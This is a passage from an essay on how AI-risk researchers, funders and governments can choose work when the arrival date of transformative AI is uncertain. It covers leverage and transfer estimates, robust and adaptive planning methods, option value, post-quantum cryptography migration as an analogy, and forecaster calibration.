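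Greenblatt expects work aimed at early arrival to transfer "pretty well" in most areas, and good examples support this. Research on making present AI systems safe, American regulation of AI and better oversight inside AI companies could all still help if AI comes in 2040, and the people who do this work can turn to other problems later. By contrast, outreach to school pupils would do almost nothing if AI comes in 2028, and the same is true of helping a candidate into a state office that might lead to national office ten years later. But a safety technique that depends on the details of today's models could lose nearly all its value if a new kind of AI replaces them. Two thirds seems reachable for some projects and far out of reach for others, so an average over the whole field would be a poor guide to any one project.

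Early-aimed work can even do harm if AI comes late, which makes t negative. Greenblatt thinks this is usually not a big problem but wants people to keep it in mind. A reader who replied was sceptical, arguing that Anthropic and other companies use the prospect of early AI to justify pushing the frontier forward themselves. If the harm is a fifth as large as the good late-aimed work would do, and the chance of early arrival is 25%, early leverage has to be more than 3.6 times as high to make up for it.

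It is also too harsh to assume that late-aimed work is useless if AI comes early. Nesov, in *Short Timelines don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, argues that people could hand even a hopelessly incomplete line of alignment research to the first capable AI researchers to continue. If late-aimed work keeps a fifth of its value this way, early-aimed work has to keep 73% of its value if AI comes late, rather than 67%. With the higher leverage, it has to keep 60% rather than 50%.

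Everything above assumes linear returns, which suit one person choosing her own work. For a whole community, the four-period model still assigns some effort to late dates, which is compatible with Greenblatt's claim that most talent should go to early ones.

### A career choice with numbers

Trevor Levin puts figures on leverage in an essay for the blog Multiplier. He prefers to ask when the most important decisions about AI will be made rather than when AI will reach a given level of ability, because many of those decisions come before or after that milestone. Greenblatt gave him a rough estimate of how the importance is distributed: 15% before 2029, 25% in 2029 to 2032, 20% in 2033 to 2036 and 40% later. To allow for leverage, Levin triples the share before 2029 and divides the share after 2036 by three. The shares become 44%, 24%, 19% and 13%, so the period before 2029 goes from having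 the smallest share to the largest.

He applies this to someone who could spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy, which would make her 40% more effective from 2029 through 2036. Before the adjustment for leverage, she would lose 15 points of importance by studying for two years and gain 40% of the next 45 points, or 18, so she should study. After the adjustment, she would lose 44 points and gain about 17, so she should start work at once.

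Levin took the multipliers from an internal survey that the funder Coefficient Giving ran in 2024, which asked a slightly different question, and he says they may be totally wrong. They don't need to be accurate for this choice, because the gain of 18 is smaller than the loss once work before 2029 has 1.2 times the leverage of work in the eight years after.

A more important weakness is the assumption that she would be as useful in her first two years as later on. If she did only a third as much good while learning the job, the loss from studying would fall from 44 points to 15, and the degree would again be the better choice. Many people who worry about AI are young, and for them inexperience may outweigh the leverage of the next two years. Levin isn't sure the AI safety field needs to change its current mix of work much, so his conclusion is milder than Greenblatt's.

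### The older theory of timing

In 2014 Ord wrote *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* for the Global Priorities Project, and his advice looks almost like the opposite of Greenblatt's. At the time, the median expert in one survey gave an even chance of human-level AI by 2040, and Ord thought most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away.

Ord argued that the further off a threat is, the harder it is to see what it will look like and what would help. Someone who spends ten years on the safety of self-improving AI may then learn that another risk mattered more, or that mainstream researchers would have solved the problem anyway. So he found it quite plausible that specific research done when he was writing was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

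Other kinds of work are worth more if they come early. A movement heading in the wrong direction gains most from a correction at the start. People who acquire a skill or political influence early have longer to use it. An hour spent recruiting might produce a hundred hours of work later, at least until the movement has reached everyone who is easy to persuade. Some research has to be done in sequence, with each stage finished before the next can start. Ord was least sure about this last point, because business examples suggested that sequential work requires a head start of only a couple of years.

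He therefore recommended spending a decade mostly on setting direction, building skills and recruiting, and doing more of the direct research afterwards. He made exceptions for research that would show whether a risk was real, win academic respect or give a new movement a shared focus.

That decade is now over, and the same theory has different implications depending on the forecast. Someone who expects AI within five years should mostly do direct work, because recruitment has little time to produce results and she can see the problem far better than Ord could in 2014. Someone preparing for 2045 is about as far from the event as Ord was then, so nearsightedness is still a reason for her to build up people, money and influence that could serve many purposes. Greenblatt's point about early AI arriving in a familiar world applies the same idea to a choice between dates.

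Cotton-Barratt built two models of the problem the next year. He compared work on AI that comes "soon" (by about 2035) with work on AI that comes "later" (in the five decades after that). He assumed that the difficulty of the safety problem is uncertain by several powers of ten. Each doubling of the total work then adds about the same chance of success, so one extra unit of work adds an amount inversely proportional to the total.

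His model of direct value multiplies three ratios:

- the chance that AI comes soon, divided by the chance that it comes later;
- how relevant today's work is to the soon problem, divided by how relevant it is to the later one;
- the total work that people will do on the later problem, divided by the total for the soon problem.

The median estimates from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford were 0.22, 1.5 and 10. Their product is 3.3, so by these estimates an extra unit of work on early arrival did about three times as much good as one on late arrival, even though AI was much less likely to come early.

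The totals include all the work that anyone will do before the deadline. As a reader of Ord's 2014 essay had explained, a researcher who solves the easy problems first leaves the hard ones for those who come later, so starting early gains little in itself. If AI comes soon, an extra hour is valuable because few people will have worked on the problem by then. The number working on it today matters only as part of that total.

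Cotton-Barratt's growth model assumes instead that work attracts more work. If someone adds 1% to all the work done so far, the total stays 1% higher for good, so the date of the deadline doesn't affect the calculation. The value of new work then depends on how much people have already done. The median estimate was that they had done three times as much on the later problem as on the sooner one, which gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66 and makes work on the later problem about 1.5 times as valuable. He built the models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them. He concluded that work aimed at the later problem is valuable mainly because it attracts attention and more work, so people should design it to do that.

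The inputs were uncertain. Estimates of the ratio of total work ranged from 1.4 to 30, and changing that figure alone moves the direct model's result from 0.46 to 9.9. Probability estimates have also changed since 2015. Someone who now thinks the two periods equally likely would replace 0.22 with 1, and the soon problem would then come out ahead in both models, by 15 to 1 and 3 to 1. But the other estimates also date from 2015, and researchers have since done a great deal of work on systems like today's, so early AI is less neglected than it was.

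### Whether success is worth as much at every date

Preventing an AI takeover in 2028 does much less good if a small group of people then seizes power with the AI's help. In *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, a rough research note from Forethought in January 2026, Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill argue that most discussions of leverage leave this out. They compare three dates by which AI might have fully automated AI research.

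If automation happens by the end of 2027, one of today's leading American companies will very probably have achieved it, with no binding international agreement on such AI in place. Progress afterwards would probably be very fast. By the end of 2035, governments and businesses will have had years to get used to AI at today's level, and China may be ahead. By 2045, the United States and China are about equally likely to lead, and progress after automation would probably be slower, giving institutions more time to react.

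Taylor and MacAskill divide the ways of doing good into two kinds:

takeover impact = reduction in the risk of AI takeover × value of the future without a takeover

trajectory impact = improvement in the value of that future × chance of avoiding a takeover

Stopping people from using AI to stage a coup is an example of work on the trajectory. To compare takeover impact across the dates, Taylor and MacAskill each estimated the value of a future without a takeover. They treated this value as the chance of reaching something close to the best possible future, which requires several things to go right. Each probability in the table assumes that everything in the rows above it has gone right.

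| What has to go right | Taylor: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| No group of fewer than 20 people controls nearly all the world's resources | 76% / 80% / 75% | 80.1% / 86.5% / 80.1% |
| No other global catastrophe, such as a war or an engineered pandemic | 97% / 96% / 95% | 98.5% / 97% / 95.5% |
| Enough people with good enough values have power | 57% / 65% / 55% | 16% / 19.5% / 13.7% |
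| They reflect well and can strike bargains with people who hold other values | 50% / 55% / 40% | 34.5% / 41.6% / 40.1% |
| Value of the future as published | 0.21 / 0.27 / 0.14 | 0.044 / 0.068 / 0.043 |

(Taylor's four rounded figures for 2045 multiply to 0.16 rather than 0.14, which doesn't change her ranking.) MacAskill is much more pessimistic at every date, but only the ratios between dates matter for timing, and both Taylor and MacAskill give 2035 the highest value.

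Taylor's reasoning about the top row shows how a middle date can be best. She considers a lead in AI so large that one country could dominate the rest. She estimates that the chance of America having such a lead falls from 85% in 2027 to 35% in 2045, and that the chance of an American lead ending in a coup falls from 22% to 7%. The risk from an American lead therefore falls from about 19 percentage points to 2.5. But the chance that China has the lead rises from 10% to 50%, and she thinks half of those cases would end with a handful of people in control, so the risk from a Chinese lead rises from 5 points to 25. The two risks add up to about 20 points in 2035, less than in 2027 or 2045.

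By Taylor's estimates, the future is worth 1.29 times as much in the 2035 scenario as in the 2027 one, and by MacAskill's, 1.54 times. Suppose someone who works on preventing takeover could lower the risk by one percentage point in 2035. She has more leverage in 2027 if she could lower it then by more than about 1.3 points on Taylor's estimates, or 1.5 on MacAskill's. This assumes the two scenarios are equally likely. If she thinks 2035 is twice as likely as 2027, the thresholds rise to 2.6 and 3.1 points.

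Taylor and MacAskill find it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately pass the test for leverage, and advise these people to focus on short timelines. They advise funders to focus on timelines closer to 2035. If AI comes very soon, the field will be short of people rather than money and would struggle to use tens of billions of dollars well. With more time, funders can build up organisations gradually and may be able to hire AI workers that remain under human control.

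The advice differs partly because the field is growing. The effective altruism community, which includes many people who work on AI safety, has historically grown by 10% to 25% a year. At 25%, it would be six times as large after eight years, and a researcher's year of work would be a sixth as large a share of the total. A donor's money, however, could grow in the meantime. Under the logarithmic returns in Cotton-Barratt's models, a donor whose fund grows as fast as the field loses nothing by waiting.

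Forethought recommends that work on the trajectory focus on AI arriving more than ten years from now. Humanity is more likely to avoid an AI takeover if it has longer to prepare, so there is more likely to be a future to improve. If the chance of avoiding takeover were 60% for early AI and 80% for late AI, the same improvement would be worth a third more in the late case. Taylor and MacAskill do not know whether people could achieve a larger improvement by then. People would understand the problem better, but they might have lost their influence over whoever builds the AI, especially if a government has taken charge or the work has moved to China.

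Greenblatt is most sympathetic to this objection. He doubts that a large share of work should go to making the future better rather than preventing disaster, and that such work has more leverage at late dates, but he says he is very uncertain about both.

The estimates only weakly support any ranking of dates. Taylor and MacAskill warn that with a slightly different model, or on a different day, they could easily have found that the future is worth most if AI comes early. Nearly all the advantage of 2035 over 2027 in their table comes from the rows about values and reflection, where Taylor calls her numbers "illegible guesses" and MacAskill says he is particularly unsure about reflection. If those two rows had the same figures for 2027 as for 2035, the ratio between the two years would fall to 1.04 for Taylor and 1.06 for MacAskill. A researcher who could do even slightly more against takeover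 if AI came in 2027 would then have more leverage in that case.

As of October 2026, the 2027 scenario also leaves less than fifteen months to act, which is shorter than the lead time of most new projects. The advice to focus on that scenario can therefore apply only to people whose work would take effect almost immediately.

### How to measure leverage and transfer

Almost every number in this debate is a guess, and small changes in the guesses can reverse the advice. Cotton-Barratt noted in 2015 that replacing one colleague's estimates with another's could turn a definite preference for work aimed at early arrival into a definite preference for work aimed at later arrival. He therefore suggested putting more effort into the estimates.

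Transfer should be the easier of the two to study, because there are past cases. Some people began projects in 2022 or 2023 on the assumption that transformative AI might arrive by 2026. A reviewer could list those projects and ask researchers which of the results they still use, without telling them what date each project was aimed at. The reviewer could also check how much of the work from around 2015 that assumed AI would come in the 2040s helps with the systems companies have built since. The list should come from grant records of the time, because a list drawn up from memory would leave out many projects that came to nothing and so make transfer look better than it was.

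Neglectedness can be measured mostly by counting. Delaney's *What timelines to act on* suggests analysing how much of the safety community's effort goes to different timelines. Repeating the count every year would show how fast the totals grow and would narrow the range of 1.4 to 30 that Cotton-Barratt had to use. It would also help settle whether people who already work on AI risk are focusing too much on early dates, as Ord suspects. Whoever does the counting would have to decide how to classify projects that serve several dates, and there may be many of them.

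The claim that plans for early arrival rest on more accurate assumptions about the world is also testable. Old strategy papers state or imply which companies will lead, how they will train their AI and who will govern. A researcher could check how many of those assumptions still held after two, five and ten years. If nearly as many had failed after two years as after ten, Greenblatt's argument from familiarity would be far weaker.

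The remaining part of leverage is how much a project reduces the risk of catastrophe, and no one can observe that directly. Researchers can record whether a company adopted a safeguard or a legislature passed a law, which shows influence. But a safeguard that every company adopts may still fail against an AI more capable than the ones it was tested on.

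## The case for plans that do not depend on a date

Nobody can yet measure leverage or transfer well, and forecasts of the date can shift within months. Some planners therefore look for plans that would still make sense if their forecast were wrong. They favour measures that work well whenever the event comes, like the evacuation plan in Ord's volcano town. They also put off the most expensive steps until they see a sign that it is time to act. The town, for example, would evacuate when the ground began to shake, rather than on a date set years before.

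### Three plans and three ways to choose

Suppose a funder can afford only one of three plans. The crash programme prepares for AI arriving early, though some of its work stays useful if AI arrives later. The long build trains people and founds institutions, which achieve nothing if AI arrives before they are ready. The steady programme does the same modest amount of good whenever AI arrives. The funder gives early arrival a 20% chance, middle arrival 30% and late arrival 50%. The figures for how much good each plan does are invented.

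| Plan | Early | Middle | Late | Expected value | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash programme | 12 | 6 | 4 | 6.2 | 4 | 6 |
| Long build | 0 | 8 | 10 | 7.4 | 0 | 12 |
| Steady programme | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5 | 7 |

Regret is again a plan's shortfall from the best plan for the date on which AI actually comes.

Each way of choosing picks a different plan. The long build has the highest expected value, the steady programme has the best worst case, and the crash programme has the smallest largest regret. A funder who trusts the probabilities should choose the long build. But if 7 percentage points move from late arrival to early arrival, the crash programme has the higher expected value, and Greenblatt's April revision for 2028 was about twice that size. The other two rules ignore the forecast, which protects the funder if it is bad. (Ord counts minimising regret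 as a mistake.)

The steady programme is the only one of the three that does equally well at every date, but it has the lowest expected value. It beats the crash programme's worst case by one point and gives up 7 points if AI comes early. A plan that doesn't depend on a date therefore has to come reasonably close to the best plan for each date, not just do some good at every one.

### Running a plan through many futures

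Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, developed a method called robust decision making to find plans like that. It is meant for what RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* calls deep uncertainty, when decision makers do not know, or cannot agree on, how actions lead to results or how likely future events are. Robust decision making starts with a proposed plan and looks for the futures in which that plan would fail, whereas the usual approach is to agree on a forecast and then rank the options. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, argues that on problems like climate change, searching for better predictions can be counterproductive and sometimes dangerous.

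The planners first list their goals, the actions open to them and the factors they are unsure about. Analysts build a computer model that connects these and run the plan through hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions. They then look for the few conditions that best distinguish the runs in which the plan missed its goals from the rest. The planners change the plan to deal with those conditions, and the analysts run it again.

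Around 2000, Lempert and a colleague used the method to study whether governments should cut greenhouse gas emissions with a carbon tax alone or add subsidies for clean technology. They used a model with thirty uncertain inputs to generate 1,611 futures. All of them matched the economic record from 1950 to 2000, but their emissions by the middle of this century differed by up to a factor of ten. The tax alone did best when new technology spread easily and climate damage was small, but in those futures the combination was only slightly worse. In the others, the tax alone could be much worse than the combination. Someone unsure which kind of future to expect therefore had good reason to choose the combination. The researchers also ran a computer search for further futures that would overturn this conclusion and found none.

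The funder in the table can do the same by hand. The long build fails if AI comes early, so the funder moves part of the budget into a small emergency team and a stock of ready-made safeguards. Suppose this lowers the plan's value by 1 point if AI comes in the middle period and by 2 if it comes late, but raises it from 0 to 7 if AI comes early. The repaired plan has an expected value of 7.5, a worst case of 7 and a largest regret of 5, so it beats all three original plans by every rule.

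It also does well under other forecasts. The next table gives expected values for different chances of early arrival, with the chance of middle arrival fixed at 30%.

| Chance of early arrival | Crash programme | Long build | Steady programme | Repaired long build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.4 | 8.4 | 5.0 | 7.6 |
| 20% | 6.2 | 7.4 | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| 30% | 7.0 | 6.4 | 5.0 | 7.4 |
| 40% | 7.8 | 5.4 | 5.0 | 7.3 |

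The repaired plan is never more than 0.8 below the best one, while the long build can fall short by 2.4 and the crash programme by 3.0. Two funders who put the chance of early arrival at 10% and 40% could both accept this plan, even though they would probably never agree on a forecast.

The result depends on how much the repair achieves. If the emergency team raised the early value only to 4, the repaired plan's expected value would be 6.9, and the funder would give up half a point of expected value for protection. Diminishing returns make it more likely that a repair will sacrifice little expected value.

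A more serious limit is that the futures come from the planners' own assumptions, so all 1,611 of them will leave out any possibility the planners did not think of. The carbon study could at least check its model against fifty years of economic data, but there is no such record for transformative AI. Planners still have to decide how much a failure matters in a future they consider unlikely, which is hard without some idea of its probability.

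### Deciding in advance what will trigger a change

Planners can make a plan robust by repairing it today, or by writing down now what would make them change it later. Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues developed the second approach for Dutch water management and described it in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (2013). When new Dutch climate scenarios came out in 2006, officials had to revise every long-term plan that relied on the old ones. The government wanted plans that would outlast the next set.

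Under this method, planners first work out the conditions in which a measure would stop working, and only then use scenarios to estimate when those conditions might occur. A dike that can cope with a one-metre rise in sea level will fail at the same height whether the sea reaches it in 2060 or 2110. The finished plan looks like a metro map, showing what to do first, which measures could follow, and what conditions should prompt planners to switch between them.

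The switch has to begin before the old measure fails, and how long before depends on the lead time:

trigger level = failure level − (yearly change × lead time in years)

Suppose the dike needs a storm barrier once the sea has risen one metre, and the barrier takes ten years to build. Work must start when the sea has risen 90 centimetres if it is rising one centimetre a year, or 80 centimetres if it is rising two.

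Triggers are harder to set when growth is exponential. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found that the length of tasks AI could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019 (reported in Jack Clark's newsletter, *Import AI 405*, 2025). Suppose a government needs a safeguard in place by the time AI can do a month of human work (about 167 hours), and the safeguard takes two years to introduce. If the doubling time is seven months, work on the safeguard must start when AI can do tasks of about fifteen hours. If the doubling time is four months, work must start when AI can do tasks of just under three hours, and a month-long task may still seem remote.

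A good trigger must also be reliable, neither missing real changes nor setting off false alarms. Haasnoot and colleagues found that the targets officials care about most can make poor triggers, because they often concern rare extremes. A river may go twenty years without a serious flood while the risk of one keeps rising. For the same reason, a disaster caused by AI would be a poor trigger. The if-then commitments some AI companies have made use test results instead.

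This helps only if someone acts when the trigger is reached. The carbon study assumed that governments would follow their own rules for changing the tax, and it did not examine how one legislature could bind the next. A government that announces a trigger for strict AI rules may lose office before the trigger is reached, or may by then face companies with more to lose from the rules.

### What waiting is worth

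Tying an expensive step to a trigger delays it, and the delay can itself be valuable. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher argued that putting off an irreversible decision, such as developing a wild valley, has an extra benefit because people may later learn more about what they would lose. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to business investment. A company that builds a factory today gives up the chance to wait for better information, and it should count that loss as part of the factory's cost. The benefit of keeping a choice open is called option value.

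Suppose a project costs 30, and nobody can recover that money once the project has started. There is a 40% chance that AI comes within ten years. If it does, the project is worth 100, and otherwise it is worth nothing.

value of starting now = 0.4 × 100 − 30 = 10

If the funder can wait two years and then learn for certain whether AI will arrive within the ten years, it will pay only if the project is needed.

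value of waiting = 0.4 × (100 − 30) = 28

The option to wait is therefore worth 18, but only if the evidence is perfect and comes in time. If a warning appears in only half the cases where AI is coming, the value of waiting falls to 14. If three in ten of those warnings also come too late to finish the project, it falls to 9.8, and starting now is slightly better. As with Ord's treaty, waiting helps only if the evidence arrives at least one lead time before the event.

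A funder can often shorten the lead time cheaply. Suppose the warning is perfect, but the project is so slow that waiting makes it late in six cases out of ten. Waiting is then worth 11.2. If spending 3 today on designs and permits cuts this to one case out of ten, the value of waiting rises to 22.2 after subtracting the 3.

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), an essay from the Institute for Law & AI, recommends this kind of preparation to governments. It advises them to avoid heavy regulation for now but build the institutions, legal powers and sources of information they would need to regulate well later. Because these take a long time to build, it argues, a government that waits until the risks are unmistakable will probably be too late.

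They expect the cost to fall on taxpayers, with a negligible burden on AI companies. A negligible burden is more plausible for hiring experts than for reporting requirements, which are also on their list. The option also needs upkeep, since an agency with little to do for ten years may lose its best staff and its budget.

### The move to quantum-resistant cryptography

Governments already face this kind of problem in cryptography. Much of today's encryption relies on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in a reasonable time. A large enough quantum computer could solve them, but as far as the public knows, nobody has built one. Replacement methods, known as post-quantum cryptography, run on ordinary computers. The US standards agency, NIST, published its first set in August 2024.

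An attacker can do damage before the machine exists, by recording encrypted messages now and decrypting them once it does. The mathematician Michele Mosca has a simple rule for deciding when to start replacing the old encryption. Let x be the number of years the data must stay secret, y the years it takes to migrate to the new methods, and z the years until someone has a code-breaking machine. An organisation should start now if:

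x + y > z

Suppose a health service has records that must stay secret for ten years, and moving to new encryption takes five. If it starts today, the last record it sends under the old encryption, in year five, must stay secret until year fifteen. If a machine that can break the old encryption arrives in year twelve, the service will expose about three years of records. If it waits four years to start, it will expose about seven.

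The health service can use this rule without knowing the date. Someone who expects the machine in eight years and someone who expects it in fourteen should both start now. Only someone confident that it is more than fifteen years away has a reason to wait.

People who think in probabilities care about the chance that the machine arrives within x + y years. For the *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, Mosca and Piani surveyed 26 experts, who on average put the chance at 28–49% within ten years and 51–70% within fifteen. (The experts chose from ranges of probability, so the lower figure averages the bottoms of those ranges and the higher figure averages the tops.) On these figures, the health service's last records are more likely than not to be exposed if someone has copied them. Mosca and Piani's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024 Executive Summary*, which covers the previous survey,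 gave about 19–34% for ten years.

The survey has weaknesses. PostQuantum's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025* (2026), a commentary by a security consultant, points out that the number of experts fell from 37 to 26 in two years and that none of them is based in China. One of the ranges the experts could choose ran from 30% to 70%, so a few changed answers can change the average a lot. Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024* (2024) discloses that Mosca and Piani work for a company that sells quantum-safe products.

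However, recent research suggests that the date may have moved closer. In 2019, researchers estimated that breaking a standard key for RSA, a widely used encryption method, would take 20 million physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. By May 2025 the estimate was under a million. PostQuantum reports that, after the survey closed, another design brought it below 100,000 on aggressive assumptions. *Quantum Horizon* (2026) describes a separate estimate of under half a million qubits for the type of key that protects Bitcoin, but notes that hardware models and expert surveys still differ.

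Much of this doubt need not change the decision. If the true ten-year chance were only 14%, half the survey's lower figure, a hospital would still be taking about a one in seven risk with a record it sends today and must keep secret for ten years.

Official deadlines have moved earlier. In 2022 the American government aimed to remove as much of the quantum risk as feasible by 2035. An executive order of June 2026 (Federal Register, 2026) directed the budget office to set new deadlines for the most important federal systems other than national security systems. The covered systems must use post-quantum methods for key establishment (how two parties agree on a secret key) by the end of 2030 and for digital signatures by the end of 2031. The remaining systems have until 2035, according to MeriTalk's *OMB Issues Marching Orders to Agencies for PQC Migration*. The European Union's target for critical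 infrastructure is the end of 2030, and Canada's for high-priority government systems is the end of 2031.

It makes sense to migrate key establishment first. An attacker can record a key exchange today and break it years later, but logging in with a forged signature requires a working quantum computer at the time of the login. In Mosca's terms, x, the time the information must stay secure, is close to zero for a login and may be decades for a medical record.

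Ann Dunkin, a former chief information officer at the US Department of Energy, told FedScoop that 2031 was "way too late" (*Agencies have four months to finalize quantum-ready migration plans*). She may be right for some data. If an agency sends a message under the old encryption in December 2030 and must keep it secret for ten years, the encryption has to hold until December 2040. The surveyed experts think a code-breaking machine is more likely than not by about then. The same deadline is much safer for a message that matters for only a month, so agencies have a reason to move systems with long-lived secrets first. *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* (Coker, 2026) reported in October that NIST had published guidance on how to prioritize the most sensitive systems.

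A trigger would work badly here because a government or company that built the machine might keep it secret. Most of the experts who answered a question about covert research thought such research could shift the date by two years or more. By the time of a public demonstration, attackers could already have years of recorded messages to decrypt. When nobody can count on seeing the warning sign, a fixed calendar deadline is safer, even though the date of the event is unknown.

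Moving too early was also risky. Techzine's *Should post-quantum encryption be implemented years earlier?* recounts how two researchers in Belgium broke SIKE in 62 minutes in 2022, while it was still a candidate for the new standards. They did not need a quantum computer. An organisation that had already adopted SIKE would have had to migrate again. Waiting for the 2024 standards therefore had some value, because evidence about which method to use was likely to come soon, but waiting for certainty about the date is much harder to justify.

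Organisations can also make their decisions easier to change. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Issues Executive Order to Fast-Track Post-Quantum Migration* describes crypto-agility, the practice of putting a layer of software between applications and the encryption they use. Applications use this layer to encrypt data, and a central policy sets the encryption method. The layer costs money to build, but if someone breaks that method, the security team can change the policy without rewriting every application. The budget office requires agencies to include a crypto-agility strategy in their migration plans.

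### "No regret" policies for AI

For AI there is no agreed replacement ready to install, so it is harder to say which measures are worth taking whatever the date. In his March 2025 newsletter, Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, listed four that he had advocated: building up independent testing of AI, helping governments monitor its effects on the economy, investing in chip factories and electricity, and improving security at the leading AI companies. He called these "no regret" actions because they would help whether powerful AI came in 2030, 2035 or 2040.

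He had held a similar view for some time. In a retrospective on the early language model GPT-2, quoted in *gpt2 five years on*, he preferred a couple of ideas that are "robustly good in all futures" to a confident bet on one future. He also warned that governments seldom give back powers. Wiblin describes a similar position in his interview with Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy. Ball favours robust measures that people are unlikely to regret, and argues that many protections against catastrophe would also make ordinary AI products more reliable.

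But in the same newsletter, Clark worried that AI might arrive in late 2026 or 2027, and he wrote that his four measures would "almost certainly not" be enough if it did.

In the table of three plans, Clark's measures resemble the steady programme, which does some good at every date but still has a regret of 7 if AI comes early. His "no regret" means that people would not be sorry they had acted, though they could still be very sorry they had not done more. Even this narrower claim is open to dispute for chip factories and electricity, because someone who fears that AI will come before the world is ready could regret anything that speeds it up.

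Clark then listed stronger actions that people might want if they expected AI very soon, and would probably regret if they were wrong. AI companies could adopt security so strict that working there became unpleasant, which would slow progress and might lead them to drop the security measures later. Governments could require outside testing before a company releases a model, though this would be expensive and could cause a political backlash. Clark saw the 2024 debate over SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, as a preview of that backlash. Campaigners could dramatise particular misuses of AI to get politicians' attention, but the publicity might inspire someone to attempt them, and if the danger did not appear, people might ignore the next warning.

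Both of Clark's lists include security and testing, in a mild form on one and a severe form on the other. A planner can therefore start with the mild version and prepare for the severe one. A company could design the strict security regime, try it on one team and agree in advance which test result would extend it to everyone. A government could train its testers before making the tests compulsory. Clark later reported on radical optionality in Import AI, describing it as a third option between regulating and not regulating.

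Ball himself changed course in response to evidence. He opposed SB 1047 in 2024 but supported its successor, SB 53, in 2025, after AI models that reason step by step had impressed him. He had a year to change his mind and another bill to support. But if a stronger measure would take longer to introduce than any warning is likely to allow, planners have to decide on it now, so their estimate of the date matters again.

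## How wide the range of dates should be

A planner who cannot wait for a trigger has to rely on a forecast, and every forecast leaves out whatever the forecaster has not thought of. Most people accept that the range of dates should be wider to allow for this, but they disagree about how much wider. The amount matters because widening the range takes probability away from the dates that seemed most likely.

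### Doubt about the model

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out how to allow for the chance that one's own argument is wrong. They were writing about very unlikely catastrophes, such as a particle collider destroying the Earth. When a scientist calculates that the chance is one in a billion, she has really calculated the chance given that her argument is sound. If X is the event and A means that the argument is sound, the full chance is:

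P(X) = P(X if A) × P(A) + P(X if not A) × P(not A)

Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that the argument has a flaw, and one chance in a thousand of a catastrophe if it does. The total chance of a catastrophe is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the scientist's figure.

The same formula lowers estimates that are very high. Suppose a model of AI progress gives a 90% chance of transformative AI by 2030. A planner trusts the model at 60% and thinks the chance would be 20% if the model is wrong:

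0.9 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.54 + 0.08 = 0.62

Ord and colleagues thought the correction matters little for middling probabilities, where it might turn 10% into 10.001%. But they had in mind arguments that are nearly always sound. They used journal retractions to estimate the rate of serious flaws, which they put at more than one in a thousand. A model of AI progress has many more ways to go wrong. They suggest estimating separately whether the theory is adequate, whether the model built on it is adequate, and whether the calculations are correct. For AI, the theory might be that more computing power and better algorithms will keep making AI more capable. The model might measure ability by the length of coding tasks AI can complete, and assume that AI can do research by itself once those tasks reach a certain length. If the planner gives the theory 90%, the model 70% and the calculations 95%,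 multiplying them gives about a 60% chance that all three are sound.

The next table applies the formula to a whole curve, again with 60% trust in the model. All the figures are invented.

| By the end of | If the model is right | If the model is wrong | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 5% | 8% |
| 2028 | 50% | 10% | 34% |
| 2030 | 90% | 20% | 62% |
| 2035 | 99% | 35% | 73% |
| 2045 | 100% | 50% | 80% |
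| 2075 | 100% | 75% | 90% |

The model's own 80% interval runs from 2027 to 2030, while the combined interval runs from early 2028 to 2075. The median moves much less, from the end of 2028 to early 2030. Doubt about a model can therefore add decades to the late end of a forecast without changing the median much.

The hardest number to estimate is the chance of the event if the model is wrong. If that chance were 5% instead of 20%, the overall estimate for 2030 would be 56%, and if it were 50%, the estimate would be 74%. The planner has to get this number from outside the model, such as from other forecasters or the history of similar technologies.

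Halstead cut the AI Futures model's figures to 60% by 2030 and 80% by 2035 without using this formula. The formula gives almost the same results if he trusts the model at 80% and would otherwise expect a 20% chance by 2030 and 40% by 2035. His published figures already allow for some of the doubt about the model, so a planner who starts from them should not apply the whole correction again.

### Why stated ranges are usually too narrow

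People can test how well they judge their own uncertainty by giving ranges for quantities they can look up afterward. Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa ran the classic experiment at Harvard and described it in *A progress report on the training of probability assessors* (1969). For each quantity, people gave a low value that they thought had a 25% chance of being too high and a high value that they thought had a 25% chance of being too low. The truth should have fallen between the two half the time. According to a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025), only a third of the true values fell inside the ranges. If the errors followed a bell curve, the ranges would have had to be about 1.6 times as wide to hold half of them.

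Very wide ranges do even worse. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips reviewed the research in *Calibration of Probabilities* (1976) and found that 20% to 50% of true values fell outside ranges that should have missed only 2%. Weather forecasters seemed to be an exception. They give probabilities every day and soon learn whether it rained, whereas someone forecasting transformative AI will see the event at most once.

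The bias was smaller in *The Fake News Effect* (2020), where people's 50% ranges contained the correct answer 46.6% of the time on politically charged questions and 42.0% of the time on a question about their own performance. When they guessed a random number between 0 and 100, the figure was 54.6%, so their ranges were slightly too wide. People were overconfident mainly where they had a reason to prefer one answer. AI forecasters may be prone to the same bias, because many of them have built a career or a public reputation on a particular view of the date.

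Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, found that less than an hour of training made people 6% to 11% more accurate in forecasting tournaments that ran for four years. AI forecasters can practise on questions that resolve within months, though that may not make them much better at forecasts for the 2040s.

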